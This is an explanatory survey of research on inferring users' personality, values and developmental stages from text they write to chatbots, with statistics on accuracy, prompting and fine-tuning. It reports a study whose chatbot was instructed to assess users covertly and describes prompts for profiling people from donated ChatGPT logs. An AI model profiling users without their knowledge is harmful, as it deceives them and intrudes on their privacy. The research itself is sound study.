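# Inferring personality and values from what users write to AI systems

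## What is being inferred, and how a guess is checked

Inferring personality and values from text means estimating a person's lasting characteristics from what they have written. In the late 1990s, psychologists were matching word counts to questionnaire scores. Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT can now make such estimates from messages people type for other reasons. Some systems keep the result in a user profile, which is the set of statements about a person that a system has inferred or stored, whether or not the person can see them. These statements can shape later answers, so it matters what kind of claim each one is and how to check whether it is true.

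Suppose an office worker types this to a chatbot:

> I've rewritten these handover notes three times and they're still not right. My manager wants to skip the sign-off to save a day, but that rule is there for a reason. Can you help me say no politely?

A system might conclude that the writer is conscientious, which is a claim about a trait, or that they rank security or conformity above getting ahead, which is a claim about values. Or it might conclude that the writer treats the group's rules as final, and assign a developmental stage on that basis. None of these conclusions is certain, because a careless person whose manager blamed them for a mistake last month could have written the same words.

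### Traits, values and stages

A trait describes how someone tends to behave, think and feel over long periods. Most research uses the Big Five: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (organisation, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy, cooperativeness) and neuroticism (emotional instability). People score higher or lower on each trait, and "an extravert" is shorthand for someone who scores above most other people on extraversion.

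A value is a broad goal that a person thinks worth pursuing. The most widely used scheme comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Basic Human Values* lists ten values, among them security, conformity, achievement and self-direction, and a later version of the theory has nineteen. Schwartz holds that people in all cultures recognise these values but rank them differently. Nearly everyone cares about security to some extent, so most of the information about a person is in the ranking. People differ in what they will give up for security, and the writer of the message above is willing to give up a day's work and some of the manager's goodwill.

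A trait and a value can share a name but describe different things. *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, by Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, uses creativity as an example. People are called creative because they do creative things, but someone who values creativity would like to be creative and may never act on it. The paper's meta-analysis of 60 studies found links between the Big Five and Schwartz's values that were consistent but not generally large. The links were stronger for traits that consist mainly of thinking, such as openness, than for emotional traits such as neuroticism. An estimate of someone's traits therefore gives only a little information about their values.

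A developmental stage is a level in a theory of how adults come to understand themselves and others in more complex ways. Bronlet (2025) traces one such theory, of "ego development", to the psychologists Jane Loevinger and Susanne Cook-Greuter. People of the same age can be at different stages, and a stage describes how a person reasons more than what they conclude. Two people may both refuse to skip the sign-off, one because the company requires it and the other after working out whom the rule protects and when an exception would be justified. A short message often contains the conclusion without the reasoning.

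The same message also supports more modest claims, which a profile can easily confuse with claims about personality or values. The writer sounds frustrated, but that is a mood and may pass by evening. The wish for a polite refusal is a preference about one email. "That rule is there for a reason" expresses a belief about how things are, which could be false. Schwartz counts values as beliefs too, but beliefs about which goals are desirable. He separates them from attitudes and norms because those usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. The writer also has a manager and so presumably a job, which is a demographic fact that someone could look up.

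Facts of that last kind are easier to predict as well as to check. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) based its predictions on the pages that 58,466 American volunteers had "liked" on Facebook. Its model could tell a randomly chosen man from a randomly chosen woman 93% of the time, and its estimates of age had a correlation of 0.75 with true age. Among the Big Five traits, the highest correlation was 0.43, for openness. Satisfaction with life had the lowest correlation overall, at 0.17, perhaps because passing moods had affected the volunteers' questionnaire answers, while their likes had built up over a much longer time.

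### Self-report and its faults

Nobody can observe a trait directly, so researchers check their guesses against a proxy, usually self-report, which is a person's own answers to a questionnaire. A common questionnaire for the Big Five has 50 items, ten for each trait.

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) lists three known faults in this standard: people give answers that make them look good, they tire, and a fixed list of questions misses how their behaviour changes between settings. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, divide the wish to look good into self-deception, where people have a distorted picture of themselves, and deliberate management of others' impressions. Both introduce errors into the scores used to check a system's guesses. If a disorganised person ticks "I am always prepared", a system that correctly guesses low conscientiousness is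 scored as less accurate.

Other people's ratings offer a partial check. Derner and colleagues had each participant's partner fill in the same questionnaire. *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which ratings by people who know someone well typically correlate with that person's self-report at 0.40 to 0.60, a useful yardstick for a machine. Estimates can also be checked against behaviour. Park and colleagues found that extraversion estimated from Facebook posts correlated 0.23 with number of Facebook friends, against 0.18 for extraversion measured by questionnaire. The estimate did at least as well as the questionnaire, though neither figure is high.

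Developmental stages need a different check. In the classic tests, people complete unfinished sentences, and trained raters judge their stage from the answers. An automatic guess about stage is therefore usually compared with an expert's judgment rather than a score calculated from ticked boxes.

### The same answer twice, and the right answer

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

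A language model can judge personality consistently without judging it accurately, so a user who asks a chatbot the same question about their personality three times and gets the same reply each time has learned almost nothing about its accuracy. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave several models transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and compared the models' scores with the speakers' questionnaires. When GPT-4o Mini scored the same material three times, its agreement with itself ranged from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness, where 1 means perfect repetition. But when they tried the same model on transcripts of different lengths, its conscientiousness scores never correlated with self-report above about 0.21.

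Validity also requires that scores for different traits measure different things. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between conscientiousness and agreeableness in self-reports, but 0.44 in the scores their model estimated from language. Kind words and an absence of swearing raised both estimates, so both were partly measuring general niceness.

The reliability of the questionnaire also limits the result. In classical test theory, even a perfect measure of a trait can correlate with a questionnaire at no more than the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, so a reliability of 0.70 gives a ceiling of 0.84. Park and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their estimates correlated with self-report at 0.34 on average among people who took a 20-item questionnaire and at 0.41 among those who took a 100-item one, though a 336-item version brought no further gain. Zhu and colleagues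 used only ten items, two per trait, which may partly explain the weak results they found.

Kosinski and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion from the same consideration. Their estimates of openness from likes correlated at 0.43 with people's test scores, close to the 0.50 correlation between people's scores from two sittings of the test, so they called the likes roughly as informative as the test itself. That is a fair comparison with one short and rather noisy test, but a perfect measure of openness would have reached about 0.71.

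### What a correlation is worth

Most of these results are correlations. The correlation r says how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from -1 through 0, which means no linear relation, to 1. The number is hard to picture, but a formula turns it into a chance. If the guesses and the true scores both follow a normal distribution (strictly, a joint one), the chance that a guess puts someone on the correct side of the average is

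1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians.

The formula comes from geometry. Each person can be plotted as a point, with the guess on one axis and everything about the true score that the guess leaves out on the other. If scores are normally distributed, the points form a round cloud centred on the average. One line through the centre divides high guesses from low ones, and another divides high true scores from low ones. The angle between the lines depends only on r. The people whom the guess puts on the correct side lie in two opposite wedges between the lines. Because the cloud is equally dense in every direction, their share of all the people equals the wedges' share of the full circle. When r is 0, the lines cross at right angles and the share is one half.

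Karl Wuensch's statistics lesson *CL* (2015) uses a formula from a 1994 article by Dunlap to convert the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights into a probability. The correlation is about 0.40, so a man who is taller than average has a 63% chance of having a son who is taller than average. If two men are picked at random, there is also a 63% chance that the taller man has the taller son.

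For personality estimates, an r of 0.12 places about 54% of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50% by chance. An r of 0.27 places about 59% correctly, and 0.44 about 65%. At 0.27, a system that sorts 100 users into more and less conscientious than average will misplace about 41 of them. Errors are less likely for people far from the average and more likely for the many near it. A nine-point improvement over chance can be useful to a researcher or advertiser dealing with a hundred thousand people at once, but it is a poor basis for telling one person what they are like.

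Correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. A system that rates everyone a full point too neurotic can still have a high correlation if it ranks them correctly. Conversely, in the study by Zhu and colleagues, a DeepSeek model had the smallest average errors on several questionnaire items, but its correlations were often near zero or negative. Guesses near the middle of a scale are rarely far off, but they give little information about any individual.

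### Accuracy, baselines and kappa

Some studies sort people into two groups, those who have a trait and those who do not, instead of scoring them on a scale. They can then report accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy looks easier to understand than r but is easier to misread. It can only be interpreted against a baseline, the score a system would get with no information about the individual.

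*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of GPT-4 and four small open models on three collections of text with very different baselines. In a set of student essays, 1,233 writers were labelled high in neuroticism and 1,234 were not, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. In a set of Facebook updates, 176 of 250 labelled writers counted as high in openness, so always answering "high" would score 70%. In a set of Reddit posts, the label for high conscientiousness was so rare that always answering "no" would score 82%. An accuracy of 75% would therefore be remarkable on the essays but worse than a fixed answer on the Reddit posts.

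For this reason Di Cursi and colleagues recommend looking at each group separately. Derner and colleagues, who had 155 Czech speakers write four short letters each, show why. GPT-3.5 recognised between 84% and 91% of the letters by highly agreeable writers, depending on the wording of the prompt, which was better than the writers' own partners did. It recognised only 5% to 15% of the letters by disagreeable writers. The model rated nearly everyone as agreeable, and most people in the sample had also rated themselves that way.

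Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement between two raters for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is (p - c)/(1 - c), where p is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, and c is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept the same overall proportions. Suppose an expert and a language model each place 80 of 100 people at one stage and 20 at the next, and they agree on 84 people. By chance, they would be expected to agree on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is (0.84 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68), or 0.5.

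Stages come in an order, so placing someone one stage too high is a smaller mistake than placing them three too high. Weighted kappa accounts for this by giving each disagreement a penalty that grows with its distance. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty observed to the total expected by chance. Linear weights penalize a two-stage miss twice as much as a one-stage miss, and squared weights penalize it four times as much. The same ratings can therefore yield quite different values, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the study states its weights.

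Counting near misses as correct is not an adequate check on a model's guesses. Zhu and colleagues found that usually more than 70% of their models' scores fell within one point of the self-report on a five-point scale, but agreement beyond chance, measured by unweighted kappa, was mostly below 0.10. A program that always answered 3 would also come within one point of everyone who scored 2, 3 or 4.

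### Before chatbots, and after

The modern study of personality in text goes back to the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King, who in 1999 compared people's questionnaire scores with how often they used certain kinds of words. According to Park and colleagues' summary, people high in neuroticism wrote "I", "me" and "my" more often, and extraverts used more positive emotion words. These links were real but small. Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022) later pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people and found that the strongest correlations between Big Five traits and word categories ranged from 0.08 to 0.14. A single category therefore raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 54% at most.

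Combining thousands of weak clues gave better results, but it required more data than any laboratory had. Between 2007 and 2012 about 4.5 million people installed myPersonality, a Facebook application that gave them psychological tests and let them donate their profiles to research. Kosinski and colleagues used this data for their study of likes. Park and colleagues took the status updates of 66,732 users and fitted a separate regression for each of the five traits, using 51,060 features (words, phrases, emoticons and clusters of related terms). Users who wrote "party" and "stoked" tended to score higher on extraversion, while those who wrote "computer" and "probably" tended to score lower. When tested on 4,824 other users, the predictions correlated with self-report at 0.38 on average. Estimates from consecutive six-month periods correlated at about 0.70, within the usual range for questionnaires.

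With language models, researchers no longer need to train a model for this task. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 myPersonality users, using up to 200 status updates from each, in batches of 20. A prompt of a few sentences asked only for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait. The models worked zero-shot, meaning they had instructions but no examples or further training. The average correlation with self-report was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 across the two.

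That was a little worse than the purpose-built model had done nine years earlier. Di Cursi and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that none of their five models beat the strongest older systems, though all five are well behind the models in use in December 2026. But language models take much less work to apply to a new trait. Park and colleagues needed tens of thousands of people who had supplied both text and test scores, and had to fit a new regression for every trait. With a language model, anyone can switch from extraversion to security values or to a developmental stage by editing a sentence of the prompt. However, researchers who had collected questionnaires to train a model could also hold some back to find out how often it was wrong. A language model can be prompted to score any person on any characteristic, even where nobody has checked such scores against questionnaires.

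## Inferring personality when the system asks the questions

A language model can only score what the text contains. The office worker's message about handover notes gives some evidence about conscientiousness and almost none about extraversion. A chatbot can fill that gap by asking how the writer likes to spend an evening. The reply is elicited text, which is written in answer to questions meant to bring out personality, values or stage. In ordinary chat, people write to get something done, with no thought of being assessed.

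Elicited text should make personality easier to infer, and in some studies it does. But correlations between inferred and self-reported personality range from slightly below zero to about 0.7, and studies whose methods look similar get different results. Much of this variation comes from details of the method.

### From question to score

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, a study from the University of Tartu in Estonia, documents the whole procedure. The researchers wrote 20 open questions, four for each Big Five trait. One conscientiousness question asks how the person keeps track of commitments, and one neuroticism question asks about a recent mistake and how they handled it. The researchers preferred questions about real events to "What would you do if..." because people tend to describe an idealised self when the situation is imaginary. They also avoided naming traits, since "Are you organized?"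 invites a flattering answer. They compared their questions with the questionnaire they would later use as the standard, to keep the overlap small.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then held a short chat about each question. Its instructions set out what to look for, when to ask a follow-up and when to stop. For example, if a user talked about disagreements only in general terms, the model had to ask for a specific one and move on after two failed attempts. Each chat ended when the model judged that it had enough information, or after ten messages from the user.

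The software saves the exchange as a transcript. Keeping the questions in helps, because an answer like "only if I have to" can't be understood without the question before it. Some researchers also clean the text first. Zhu and colleagues converted their interviews to lower case and removed the punctuation. In an earlier study of 102 people, *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) also removed "stopwords", the most common words in English. Standard lists of stopwords include "I", "me" and "my", which people high in neuroticism use more often, so removing them may discard evidence.

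Next, a language model reads the transcript and scores it. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* keeps the scoring prompt separate from the interviewing prompt, so that an early guess cannot influence later questions. The scoring prompt describes each trait through six narrower facets, and the model must return a score from 0 to 120, a confidence level, some evidence and a short explanation. It must also trust behaviour more than self-description, so someone who claims to be reliable but mentions three missed deadlines should get a low score for conscientiousness.

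A model's stated confidence in its personality estimates is hard to rely on. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) added an optional line to their prompt asking for a confidence figure between 0 and 1 for each trait. According to the Tartu researchers' summary, those figures matched the model's accuracy poorly.

### Scoring item by item, and scoring more than once

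Researchers can have the model fill in a questionnaire on the person's behalf and calculate the traits from its answers, instead of asking it for five trait scores directly. In the BFI-10, a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, conscientiousness depends on two statements, "does a thorough job" and "tends to be lazy". The second is scored in reverse, by subtracting the answer from 6. If the model answers 4 for thoroughness and 2 for laziness, the score is (4 + (6 - 2))/2, or 4. Each answer concerns something fairly concrete, so a reader can check it against the transcript.

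In a study of 102 people, 94% of them men, Zhu and colleagues concluded that scoring item by item brought GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's scores closer to people's self-reports. Their evidence is the mean difference, which is the gap between the model's average score and the average self-report. For GPT-4o's openness scores, the gap shrank from 0.38 to 0.09 points, but it grew in three of the ten comparisons. A small gap also does not show that a model can tell people apart, because a program that gave everyone the sample's average score would have a gap of zero. The correlations were weak with either method (-0.09 to 0.19 for traits scored directly and -0.22 to 0.26 for single questionnaire items), so the case for scoring item by item remains unproven.

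Language models can give different scores to the same transcript on different runs, so researchers often average several runs. The benefit depends on how much the runs disagree. If any two runs correlate at ρ, the average of k runs has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k - 1)ρ)

and its correlation with self-report rises by the square root of the ratio between this figure and ρ. Suppose two runs correlate at 0.90 and each correlates at 0.25 with self-report. Averaging three runs raises the reliability to about 0.96 and the correlation with self-report only to about 0.26. Zhu and colleagues found high agreement between runs for most questionnaire items as well as for traits, so more runs would have gained them little.

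Some prompts also ask the model to reason step by step before it gives a score, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Zhu and colleagues reported little benefit, but their comparison is hard to interpret because the trait-scoring prompts they print, labelled chain-of-thought and zero-shot, contain the same three reasoning steps. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compared the techniques again with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. The highest correlation, for conscientiousness, was 0.158 without the reasoning instructions and 0.155 with them.

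### Fifteen messages with GPT-4

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, tested how much the chatbot's behaviour matters. In February 2024 they recruited 600 people in the United States and kept 566 in the final sample. Each person sent 15 messages to a chatbot running a June 2023 version of GPT-4, then filled in the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not what the study was about.

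The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions. In the assessment condition, it had to hold a natural conversation and rate the user's Big Five traits without ever revealing that it was doing so. In the acquaintance condition, it had to get to know the user and "get a sense of their character". In the assistant condition, its only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers told users either to talk as they would with someone they had just met or to use the chatbot as they would normally use ChatGPT. They randomly assigned people to the six combinations of chatbot and user instructions.

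GPT-4 then read each transcript and rated the user from 1 to 5 on every trait, in whole numbers only. The researchers averaged three such ratings and compared them with the questionnaire. These are the correlations, averaged over the five traits:

| Instruction to the chatbot | Users asked to converse | Users free to do as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Assess covertly | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Get acquainted | 0.25 | 0.19 |
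| Helpful assistant | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The correlations depended heavily on the chatbot's instruction and hardly at all on the user's. Averaged over both kinds of user, they were 0.44 with the assessment prompt, 0.22 with the acquaintance prompt and 0.12 in the third condition. These correspond to placing about 65%, 57% and 54% of people on the correct side of the average. The assessment prompt named the five traits but was otherwise similar to the acquaintance prompt, and both told the chatbot to keep collecting useful information. Naming the traits seems to have been enough to double the correlation, presumably because it led the chatbot to ask about each of them.

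It may also have led the chatbot to ask questions close to the questionnaire's own. The prompt did not prevent it from asking users whether they were organised or worried a lot. If it did ask such questions, the correlation of 0.44 partly measures whether people describe themselves the same way twice within twenty minutes.

Accuracy varied between traits. With the assessing chatbot, the highest correlation was 0.64, for neuroticism among users who were free to do as they liked, and the lowest was 0.25, for agreeableness in the same group. In the assistant condition, the correlation for conscientiousness was close to zero in both groups, and only four of the ten correlations were significant in a one-sided test. Peters and colleagues note that people who consult a chatbot out of real need might reveal more than people who do so for a study. Researchers can examine this possibility with donated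 ChatGPT logs.

Across all conditions, GPT-4 also underestimated neuroticism by about 1.6 points on the five-point scale, extraversion by 1.2 and conscientiousness by 1.0. Someone who rated themselves 3 for neuroticism would typically have received about 1.4. The correlations do not reflect this error, but it would mislead a user who read the score in a profile.

Peters and colleagues found few differences between demographic groups. They made 25 comparisons, testing whether correlations for each of the five traits differed by sex, age, race, education or income. Two comparisons, both involving income, were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Some of the errors in level differed by group. The model underestimated conscientiousness by 1.2 points for people older than the median age and by 0.9 points for younger people.

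Covert assessment did not noticeably spoil the conversation. Users rated six qualities, such as how natural and pleasant the chat was, on a seven-point scale. Average ratings were slightly higher with the acquaintance chatbot in ten of twelve comparisons, but always by less than half a point, and the researchers found no systematic pattern of significant differences. The plain assistant seemed less natural and less humanlike than either of the other chatbots, though users liked its answers. An unsuspecting user therefore has little reason to notice an assessment. Nobody told users about the assessment before they gave their ratings, so the ratings do not show how they would have felt had they known.

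The Tartu study reached similar accuracy with its fixed set of questions. Its 33 participants completed all 20 chats and then a 50-item questionnaire, and the correlations ran from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* also describes the two methods as statistically equivalent for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism, on the grounds that their average scores did not differ significantly. That goes too far, since with 33 people a test can easily miss a real difference. (Participants also rated how accurate their profiles felt, which is a separate matter from whether they were accurate.)

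### Interviews and diaries

The results are much weaker in the interviews Zhu and colleagues used. These came from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress, and the 555 speakers included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, and first-year students. Interviewers asked about the previous day, then about difficult and positive experiences and how the person coped. Each answer could last up to three minutes, and the average transcript ran to almost 3,000 words. Of the speakers, 518 had also completed the BFI-10.

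The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model from Meta and a DeepSeek model. The highest correlation for any questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". The highest for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15. For "is outgoing, sociable", all three models had correlations slightly below zero. People may say outright that they put things off, but sociability shows mainly in whom they mention and how often.

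Using a newer model, GPT-5 mini, did not improve the results. Zhu (2025) added it to the comparison in a journal version of the study, and Zhu and colleagues tested it again in 2026 on the same 518 people. Its best correlation was 0.158, which is enough to place about 55% of people on the correct side of the average. Its correlation for extraversion was -0.09.

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reached a far more favourable conclusion. Seven commercial models, without task-specific training, scored daily video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever came to mind. The scores' agreement with self-report equalled or exceeded established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by others. The average of the seven models' scores agreed best with self-report.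 Averaging across different models can cancel errors peculiar to one of them, which repeated runs of a single model cannot do.

*Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release about this work, says that the study had more than 160 participants and that the models answered personality questions as each person would. This is item-by-item scoring, but the result does not show that direct scoring would have done worse. The release also says that AI can judge personality as well as close family and friends, or better. However, it acknowledges that the study did not test AI against the judgments of friends or family, so the claim must rest on typical figures from other research.

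Like the stress interviews, these diaries and recordings were not about personality. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people reveal more when they can talk about anything than when they answer set questions about their experiences. That may be right, but the two projects also used different people, models and scoring methods, and nobody has yet run one project's method on the other's transcripts.

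### Training a model on questionnaire scores

A researcher who has both transcripts and questionnaire scores can train a model instead of relying on a prompt. Fine-tuning uses many transcripts, paired with the speakers' scores, to adjust the model's internal weights and reduce its prediction errors. A method that needs less computation uses a language model only to convert each transcript into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and then fits an ordinary regression to predict the scores from the embeddings.

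Zhu and colleagues tried both fine-tuning and embeddings in 2026, training on about 80% of their 518 people and testing on the rest. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini raised the correlation for conscientiousness to 0.69 in one training run and 0.72 in another. The correlation reached 0.63 for agreeableness and about 0.4 for neuroticism, but stayed slightly below zero for openness. For extraversion, it was 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other, although the settings were identical. The best embedding method reached 0.57 for conscientiousness and 0.53 for agreeableness.

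These are the highest figures in any of the studies here, but there are reasons to be careful with them. The test group contained only about 104 people, chosen in a single random split. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025), a version of the paper submitted in November 2025, reported correlations below 0.26 for every method. One of those methods was a regression on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which reaches 0.48 for conscientiousness in the published version. More training data also did not help in the published version. With 82 people in the training set, the same embedding method had an average correlation of 0.58 for conscientiousness, higher than with all 414. The researchers suggest that an untuned setting in the regression may be partly responsible.

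*FACET* (Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) used life-story interviews with a larger and more uniform group, 1,332 people aged 55 to 64 from the St. Louis area. Its questionnaire was also much longer, with 240 items covering six facets of each trait. The system starts from an embedding of the transcript and 75 measures of word use, such as the proportion of words expressing fear. For each facet, it learns to place people with similar scores close together and people with different scores far apart. It then combines the six facets into a trait score, giving some more weight than others.

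For 266 people who were not in the system's training data, the correlation was 0.60 for openness, 0.43 for conscientiousness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.27 for agreeableness and 0.15 for neuroticism. A much simpler model using only the 75 word measures did as well for extraversion and slightly better for neuroticism. Arumugam and colleagues mention that another team, using the same collection of interviews, found neuroticism and extraversion the easiest traits to recover, so even the order of difficulty depends on the method. Arumugam and colleagues consider their system unsuitable for decisions about individuals, such as hiring, because even for openness it accounts for only about a third of the variation between people.

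Training seems to beat prompting when researchers try both on the same material. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports the same pattern in a large sample of written answers, where agreement with self-report rose as the researchers customised the model more, and zero-shot prompting did worst. To train a model, however, researchers must first collect questionnaires from hundreds of people, and the model may not transfer to people of another age or to another kind of conversation.

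### Why the results differ

| Study | People tested | Text | Model | Questionnaire items | Range of r across traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues, covert assessment | about 190 | 15-message chat | GPT-4, prompted | 60 | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Peters and colleagues, plain assistant | about 190 | 15-message chat | GPT-4, prompted | 60 | 0.00 to 0.21 |
| *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* | 33 | 20 short chats | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 50 | 0.38 to 0.58 |
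| Zhu and colleagues, prompting | 518 | stress interviews | GPT-5 mini, prompted | 10 | -0.09 to 0.16 |
| Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuning | about 104 | stress interviews | GPT-4.1 mini, trained | 10 | -0.14 to 0.72 |
| Arumugam and colleagues | 266 | life stories | FACET, trained | 240 | 0.15 to 0.60 |

The questions asked are the best-supported cause, because Peters and colleagues changed the chatbot's instruction while keeping the scoring model, scoring prompt and questionnaire the same. The two prompted systems that asked about all five traits also have the highest correlations among the prompted systems in the table. The stress interviews asked everyone about coping, but a speaker could finish without mentioning art, tidiness or parties.

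Longer interviews improve inference up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, the highest correlation rose to about 0.22. Full transcripts did no better, so a short chat on relevant subjects can reveal more about personality than a long interview on other subjects.

Unreliability in the questionnaire used as the standard explains less of the weak results than one might expect. In the 2026 study, the internal consistency of the BFI-10, a common estimate of reliability, was 0.69 for conscientiousness and only 0.43 for openness. A reliability of 0.69 caps the possible correlation at about 0.83. Dividing GPT-5 mini's correlation of 0.158 by that cap gives an estimated correlation of 0.19 with a perfectly reliable questionnaire, which is still weak. A long questionnaire does not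 guarantee a strong result either, since FACET's worst result, for neuroticism, came from a 48-item scale.

Prompts also differ in how they tell a model to score text that contains no evidence of a trait. Zhu and colleagues defined a score of 1 as "little to no alignment with the trait's facets", so a person who never mentions other people could receive the same extraversion score as someone who says they avoid them. The Tartu prompt tells the model to score such cases in the middle of the scale. This is more sensible for the individual, but if it happens often, the scores bunch together and can no longer be used to rank people. In the 555-interview study, the models instead gave higher scores than the questionnaire did. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the questionnaire put only about 100 people in the "high" band, and the models put nearly 300 more there. A researcher with questionnaire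 data can correct scores that are all off by the same amount, but bunching is harder to correct because the scores no longer show the differences between people.

Correlations from small samples are quite noisy. With 33 people, an observed correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.64. In the GPT-4 experiment, with roughly 95 people per group, the correlation for agreeableness under covert assessment was 0.47 in one group and 0.25 in the other. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

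A model can also do well by finding a shortcut. *Text speaks louder* (Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez, 2025) studied posts by 8,600 members of an internet forum about personality. Each member had a label from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular test that sorts people into 16 types with codes such as INFP. Many psychologists doubt the test's validity. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to predict the labels. The words that best distinguished the types were the codes themselves, because members often mentioned their own type. The researchers then masked the codes and similar terms, which made up only 1.6% of the words. Performance dropped sharply, according to Dolan (2025), in *AI’s personality-reading powers aren’t always what they seem, study finds*. The placeholder that replaced the codes also became a clue in the word analysis.

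The same researchers trained models on student essays that contained no such labels. Accuracy for openness was a modest 64%, but the words associated with the trait, such as "music" and "guitar", made psychological sense.

An interview can contain similar shortcuts. A user who says "I'm an introvert" gives evidence of their personality, but a system that relies on such remarks is repeating a self-description and will do worse with people who never make one. In the stress interviews, the five groups were asked different questions, and firefighters talked about their job. If the groups also differed in average conscientiousness, a trained model could have done well by recognising the group, which would take few examples to learn. That might explain why 82 people were enough. Calculating the correlations within each group would show whether it does.

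None of these studies reports a result for the leading models of late 2026. The newest model that any of them is known to have prompted is GPT-5 mini, which was small even by the standards of August 2025. FACET appeared in November 2026 but takes its embeddings from Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. The leading models might ask better questions or notice subtler evidence, but GPT-5 mini, though much newer than GPT-4, did no better on the stress interviews than GPT-4 did as a plain assistant.

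## Inferring personality from ordinary chat history

Peters and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.12 in plain-assistant chats, but those users were chatting for a study. Researchers have since asked people to donate their actual ChatGPT logs.

Most messages in these logs are tasks, such as fixing a formula or shortening an email, and nobody steers the conversation towards the user as an interviewer would. A log may contain no evidence about extraversion unless the user once needed help with something social. Logs also differ from the Facebook posts in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, where correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.33. People write status updates to tell their friends about themselves, which is rarely why they write to ChatGPT.

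### What people leave in their logs

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) measured how much personal information ChatGPT logs contain. They collected complete chat histories in February 2026 from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, totalling 1.24 million user messages, or roughly a thousand per person. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, labelled 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information.

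That figure is on the high side because the prompt included an instruction to assume that whatever users ask about concerns them, unless they clearly say otherwise. For example, a remark about blocking trackers in Firefox counted as information about lifestyle. Over a quarter of the labelled messages concerned jobs or education. Only 11.6% of them, or about 4% of all messages, concerned mood, mental state or personality. Another 1.4% of all messages concerned family life and relationships. The personal messages were spread fairly evenly, with 52% in the first half of an average history.

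A system that builds a profile from such a log therefore has to find the few revealing messages or draw evidence from the ordinary ones. A prompt printed in *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) is meant to do both. A language model receives only the user's side of a ChatGPT history and must describe the person in at most 20 lines. It must consider both what the person talks about and how they write, including their tone, humour and emotional control, so even a request to fix a spreadsheet provides some evidence.

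The prompt also lists "omissions" among the things to consider, which is risky with chat logs. Someone who never mentions friends to ChatGPT may be lonely, or may have friends and no reason to bring them up. The output must contain only the description, so it has no separate place for the model's confidence in each line.

### The logs of 668 people

The main test of personality inference on real chat logs is *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026). In this study, 668 people in the United States and the United Kingdom donated 62,090 ChatGPT chats, an average of about 93 each, and took a standard Big Five test.

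The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three levels on each trait. The model takes in a few hundred words at a time and outputs only a label. It runs on cheap hardware, so a company could apply a model like this to all its users.

Cögendez and colleagues report that accuracy was better than random "in multiple cases", which implies that in other cases it was not. Their leading example is extraversion, for which accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection.

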